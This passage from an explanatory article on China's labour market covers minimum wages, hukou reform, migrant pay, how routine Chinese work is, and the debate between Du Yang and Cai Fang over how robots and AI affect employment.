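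Du and Pan argued that a monthly minimum wage suits migrants badly because they work long hours. If the minimum is 600 yuan a month for a 40-hour week, an employer who pays 600 yuan for 61 hours a week meets the monthly rule but pays a third less per hour than the intended rate. Du and Pan recommended an hourly minimum instead. Their comparison shows the reach of the rules but does not estimate how a higher minimum affects wages or jobs.

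That effect matters for the Lewis debate because Meng names minimum wages as one cause of the rise in migrants' pay. In her data for 2008 to 2013, many migrants' first month's pay was at the legal minimum, especially in coastal cities. Minimum wages are a reasonable explanation for the lowest-paid workers in those years, but they explain the earlier period less well. In Knight and colleagues' surveys from that period, the incomes of self-employed migrants, who have no minimum wage, grew even faster than those of employees.

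Long hours remain a problem. Writing for interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, Meng describes migrants who work nearly 60 hours a week because their base pay is tied to the local minimum wage and only overtime raises their earnings much. But Li, Zhao and Fan (2024), in *The Effects of China's Minimum Wage*, found that increases in the minimum wage at first reduced job opportunities for migrant workers.

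### The gains from hukou reform

Cai and Du ended their 2011 paper by calling for labor market institutions that could accommodate a merged rural and urban workforce. In a Chinese article the same year, Cai Fang (蔡昉) wrote that giving migrants urban hukou would raise their spending and help the shift to consumption-led growth. In 2014, Du, Cai, Qu Xiaobo and Cheng Jie published an article on the gains from hukou reform in *Economic Research* (经济研究), a leading Chinese economics journal.

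The more people barriers keep out of the workforce, the more workers reform can add, so the figures of Du's critics strengthen his case for reform. In 2002, 20 percent of rural workers migrated. According to Meng's slides, letting families settle in cities would have raised this to at most 27 percent, and also easing the land rules and giving villagers better information about jobs would have raised it to at most 34 percent.

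Longer stays would matter just as much. Meng estimates that migrants spend fewer than ten years of a roughly 35-year working life in cities. With 15 million arrivals a year, cities would have 150 million migrants at any time if each stayed for ten years, and 300 million if each stayed for twenty. Golley and Meng projected that the same doubling could happen under different rules, through longer stays, more arrivals or both, assuming that cities had work for everyone.

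Both camps therefore wanted hukou reform. They differed more over industrial policy. Meng feared that officials who believed in an absolute labor shortage would push out low-wage factories too early and leave less-educated farmers without jobs to move into.

### Wages and migration since 2008

Later wage data partly support Cai and Du's claims. According to IZA World of Labor's *The Chinese labor market, 2000–2016*, migrants' real weekly wages doubled from 280 yuan in 2008 to 560 in 2016. Such growth is hard to reconcile with an unlimited supply of workers at a fixed wage. But urban workers' wages also doubled, from 410 to 830 yuan, so they earned 48 percent more than migrants in 2016, compared with 46 percent more in 2008.

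The CULS shows a similar pattern. Rural migrants earned about 70 percent as much per hour as locals in 2023, barely up from 68 percent in 2005, though the later wave covers more cities. Migrants' pay seems to have mostly stopped converging with urban residents' soon after Cai and Du measured the convergence.

The number of migrants has grown slowly. Cheung (2025) reports an official count of nearly 300 million, up 9 percent in a decade. That count includes everyone with rural hukou who works outside farming, even close to home, so it does not show the doubling that Golley and Meng projected. In a recent article, Meng puts the number of rural-to-urban migrants at 170 million. Knight and colleagues had projected 292 million in cities and towns by 2020.

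Migration grew slowly despite much higher pay, as Du's account would predict. This doesn't rule out barriers to migration, though, because the 2014 hukou reform was not a full test of them. The government's urbanization plan for those years steered migrants toward small cities and towns, while many of the best-paid jobs were in large cities.

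## Automation, artificial intelligence and employment policy

As migrants' wages rose, Chinese factories had more reason to buy machines and programs that let them produce the same output with fewer workers. Du has measured how much of Chinese work is routine, meaning that it follows set rules closely enough for a machine or program to take it over. His views on AI, by contrast, appear in newspaper articles and are based on his reading of history.

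### How routine is Chinese work?

Economists often use O*NET, a US Labor Department database of the tasks in each occupation, to judge how routine a job is. Applying it to China assumes that Chinese workers do the same tasks as Americans in the same occupation. Du and four co-authors tested that assumption with survey answers from workers in 47 countries. The World Bank Economic Review published the study as Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2022), *Technology, Skills, and Globalization*. Most of the figures below come from the longer working paper, Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019), *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation*, as revised in 2021.

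The answers came from an OECD survey of adult skills in 37 countries, World Bank surveys of city workers in nine more, and the 2016 wave of the CULS for China. The authors turned them into a measure in four steps:

1. They searched the American answers for the questions that, averaged by occupation, best matched the O*NET scores.
2. They used those questions to give each worker in every country an analytical, an interpersonal and a routine score.
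3. They shifted the scores so that all were positive, then compared the routine score with the average of the other two: routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln((analytical + interpersonal) / 2).
4. They rescaled the result so that the American average is zero and one unit is one American standard deviation.

| Score | What raises it | Correlation with O*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Solving problems, reading news or professional journals at least monthly, any programming | 0.77 |
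| Interpersonal | Supervising others, giving presentations | 0.72 |
| Routine | Being unable to change the order of tasks, filling out forms at least monthly, never giving presentations | 0.55 |

Before the final rescaling, a worker with a routine score of 3 and other scores of 1 and 2 gets ln(3) − ln(1.5), or about 0.69. A worker with a routine score of 1.5 and other scores of 2 and 4 gets about −0.69.

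The routine score matters most here, but it matches O*NET least well. Presentations also count twice, since a worker who never gives one is scored as both more routine and less interpersonal. The measure excludes manual work because the surveys had only one question on it, which could not distinguish a repetitive physical job from a varied one. Even so, machine operators scored as highly routine, as they should.

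Work in poorer countries was more routine, especially among managers, professionals and technicians. Differences in the mix of occupations explained only about a fifth of the variation between countries. Most of the remaining explained variation came from people with the same kind of job doing different work. Computer use accounted for about 41 percent of the variation and workers' skills for 28 percent. For low-skilled workers, a country's place in global supply chains mattered more than skills.

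Chinese jobs were considerably more routine than American jobs. About 50 percent of Chinese workers used a computer, compared with 75 percent in the United States, and this difference corresponds to an estimated 0.27 units of routine intensity, or 40 percent of the gap between the two countries. That implies a total gap of about 0.7 units, well above the average of 0.45 for the low- and middle-income countries in the study. Estimates of automation risk based on American job descriptions will therefore probably be inaccurate for China.

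The Chinese figure also has weaknesses. It comes from six large cities, and although the researchers adjusted the sample to match the occupations of urban China, this cannot account for how a clerk's work differs in a small town. The CULS had no literacy test, so they estimated Chinese literacy from patterns in other countries. They also describe their results as associations, not proof that giving an office more computers would make its work less routine.

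Lewandowski and colleagues cite an earlier, 2018 report by Du and Park as evidence that routine-intensive occupations had become more important in China in recent decades while declining in rich countries.

AI has made the measure of how routine a job is less useful for judging whose job is at risk. Programming, solving problems and reading professional journals all count as non-routine, but language models now do all of them. A low score, which meant some protection from the computers and robots of 2016, means much less in 2026.

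Du also contributed to the European project UNTANGLED, including its common framework, studies at the level between single firms and whole economies, and work with outside groups. His project biography does not credit him with any particular finding.

### Du's argument about AI

Du does not seem to have published his own estimate of how robots or AI affected jobs in Chinese firms. His fullest statement on the subject is his August 2026 article in *Study Times*, the party newspaper. The article explains an official plan, so readers cannot always distinguish the plan from Du's own judgment.

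He accepts that AI is new in one respect, because it can perform cognitive tasks. But earlier technologies saved labor too, and he argues that such technologies need not reduce total employment if governments respond well. The firms and industries that adopt a technology lose jobs, but their suppliers and customers may gain some, and faster growth creates others.

If a parts maker buys robots and cuts its prices, a carmaker that buys the parts can sell cheaper cars, and more of them, and will need more people to sell and repair them. If the parts maker keeps its old prices, the carmaker gains nothing and hires nobody. This is presumably why Du, writing about jobs, also asks for reforms to the way prices form and pass through the economy.

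Du writes that manufacturing will need fewer people as its productivity grows, and he doesn't expect factories to rehire the workers they shed. He writes that services will have to employ more people. He points to health care, elder care and childcare, which employ a much smaller share of workers in China than in rich countries that aged earlier, and to education, research and technical services.

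He also wants the government to protect workers who lose out and to narrow the income gaps that new technology creates. He proposes an early-warning system to track employment risks by region, industry, group of workers and time of year. He says little in the article about how much protection displaced workers should get or who should pay for it. Du writes that China's experience has repeatedly confirmed the link between labor-saving technology and job growth, but he cites no study.

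### Fewer workers, more graduates

The population projections are the most reliable part of the article. Du expects the number of people aged 20 to 59 to fall by 39.67 million between 2026 and 2030, while the number aged 16 to 24 keeps growing until about 2033. He does not name the source, but everyone in both groups has already been born, so large errors are unlikely.

A decline of nearly 8 million people a year gives the economy some room to lose jobs without leaving more people out of work. However, the jobs that retirees leave, such as bricklaying, may not suit the people entering the workforce, who have much more schooling.

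Du discussed the graduates' problem in his June 2026 *Economic Daily* article. New workers now average more than 14 years of schooling, compared with 11.3 for the whole working-age population. He concedes that such a large supply of skilled workers can make skilled jobs harder to find. But industry needs many skilled workers at a competitive cost to upgrade, so the same supply may help the economy in the long run.

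The competitive cost of engineers helps the firms that hire them, but it means lower pay for the engineers than they would otherwise get. The benefit also depends on firms hiring them. In the same article, Du writes that more than half of human capital comes from practice and learning outside formal schooling. A graduate who cannot get a first job misses most of that learning, and industry does not get the skilled worker it was supposed to benefit from.

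### What robots did to factory jobs

Chinese research on industrial robots can be used to test Du's reading of history, though most of it uses data from before 2020. It counts against the part of his argument about suppliers and customers. In *资本偏向型技术进步新特征及其对劳动力市场的影响机制研究* ("New features of capital-biased technological progress and their effect on the labor market"), Gan Chunhui and Jiang Hong (2022) studied listed manufacturers from 2012 to 2019. They found that when firms automated, their suppliers and customers also modernized and cut jobs, although wages rose.

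Song Xuguang and Zuo Mahuaqing (2022), in *工业机器人如何影响中国劳动力市场？* ("How do industrial robots affect China's labor market?"), also found that the harm to employment spread along supply chains. However, studies of listed firms can miss new jobs, since many would appear in small companies or in services.

Household data do not have this problem, because they track people wherever they work. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a worker's exposure to robots lowered employment by 7.5 percent and hourly wages by 9 percent. Those who stayed employed worked 14 percent more hours. These findings are harder to reconcile with Du's account, although comparing more exposed workers with less exposed ones cannot measure growth that helps everyone.

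Other results support Du's view. Lin Xin and Li Chunding (2023), in *国内外工业机器人应用对制造业就业的影响分析* ("The effect of domestic and foreign industrial robots on manufacturing employment"), compared Chinese cities using census data and found that domestic robots created more local factory jobs than they replaced. Robots abroad could raise or lower local factory employment, depending on whether they affected trade in components or in finished goods.

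Dong, Pan and Chi (2022), in *工业机器人如何重塑中国就业结构？* ("How do industrial robots reshape China's employment structure?"), estimated that robots explained about 12.6 percent of the fall in manufacturing's share of jobs relative to services between 2013 and 2017. They found no significant rise in manufacturing unemployment. The change came mostly from new workers choosing service jobs, and robots did not significantly move existing factory workers into services. If AI works the same way, most of the shift between sectors will come from young people choosing different jobs when they start work.

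Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, asked whether robots helped cities when export growth slowed. For an export slowdown of average size, having relatively many new robots rather than relatively few was associated with employment about 0.16 percentage points higher. The gain is small and relative to other cities. A factory that keeps its orders by automating may be taking them from a factory elsewhere in China.

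On balance, robots did not cause mass unemployment in China, but they hurt many of the workers most exposed to them. Du's claim that total employment can withstand automation is better supported than his argument that suppliers and customers will make up the losses.

### Hiring since AI arrived

So far AI has had little visible effect on total employment. China's urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2 percent in 2025, according to Li's *New policies seek to boost employment* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai on 21 October 2026, Du chaired a panel on AI and work where Mark Pearson of the OECD presented a survey of 8,000 employers in 14 countries, including the United States, Japan and several in Europe. Sina Finance's *2026外滩年会｜当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？* (2026) ("How should institutions adapt as AI reshapes the labor market?") reports that 11 percent of the surveyed firms using AI had reduced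 their workforce, and that only 9 percent of those attributed the cuts to AI, or about 1 percent of all AI-using firms in the survey.

An early effect of AI is more likely to appear in hiring than in layoffs, though, because employers can stop recruiting. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, says that employers are pulling back from new entry-level positions rather than dismissing their staff.

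ShanghaiTech University's *AI 时代的中国劳动力市场* ("China's labor market in the AI era") used 743 million recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026 and, after trying to remove the effects of the business cycle, found a shortfall in hiring demand due to AI. It attributes the shortfall to firms splitting up jobs and combining the remaining duties, rather than abolishing whole occupations. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, and the effects of AI are difficult to separate from those of a weak economy. But the finding agrees with Zhang's, and both describe a problem for the age group that Du expects to keep growing until 2033.

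At the Shanghai panel, Cai Fang said that some employers were neither hiring nor firing while they waited to see what AI could do. He expected clearer effects after this period.

The larger uncertainty is whether there will continue to be new tasks that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. Du's argument depends on such tasks, and past experience alone does not guarantee them. When earlier machines took over some work, rising demand created jobs because people were still needed for things the machines could not do, including many office tasks. Cheaper AI services may also increase demand, but if AI can do most of the additional work too, output will grow without much hiring.

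Some of the services Du names are more promising than others. An old person who needs help getting out of bed still needs someone to come to the house. Research and technical services, which Du recommends for educated young people, are much more exposed to AI. Guo Jinhui (2026), in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？* ("Is AI taking jobs or making them?"), cites a paper by Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo which finds that most researchers are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in the short run and optimistic in the long run. Du's position is similar, but much of the optimism comes from the same history.

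Evidence on AI itself is still limited. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* ("How does progress in AI affect inequality?"), Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) reviewed the research and called for better measures of which firms use AI and more studies of young people and junior jobs.

### Cai Fang's proposals

Cai is more worried about AI than Du is and calls for more action. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) contains a translation of his article from the front page of *Study Times* in June 2026. He expects AI to move from work of average skill to the most expert work, and then, combined with robots, into manual jobs. He thinks the resulting mismatch between workers and jobs may be irreversible.

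He is also concerned about timing. On the Shanghai panel he argued that firms may replace workers well before AI raises productivity across the economy, so the new demand that should create jobs arrives late. In the meantime, people who lose good jobs take worse ones. Du allows for losses along the way but says much less about how long they might last.

Cai wants to move from minimum wages toward living wages, set by what a worker needs to live on. He would also turn the pension scheme for rural and non-employed urban residents into a basic pension for every older person, with no contributions required. Both proposals are much more specific than Du's call to protect displaced workers and narrow income gaps.

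The pension is safer than the living wage because it would help people with broken work histories even if AI destroyed few jobs. In the 2023 CULS, one in five rural migrants had no pension coverage. A living wage could reduce employment by making workers more expensive just as machines get cheaper. Li, Zhao and Fan found that minimum wage increases at first reduced migrants' job opportunities.

In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidance on AI and employment. According to Yuan (2026), in *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* ("Two kinds of addition for stable jobs in the AI era"), the guidance calls for assessing AI's effects on jobs in advance and encourages firms to try a buffer period before workers become unemployed. Du had written about assessing effects on employment in August, but he was discussing an existing government plan, so the guidance is not evidence of his influence. A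 buffer period would help employees who are about to lose their jobs, but not graduates who have yet to be hired.
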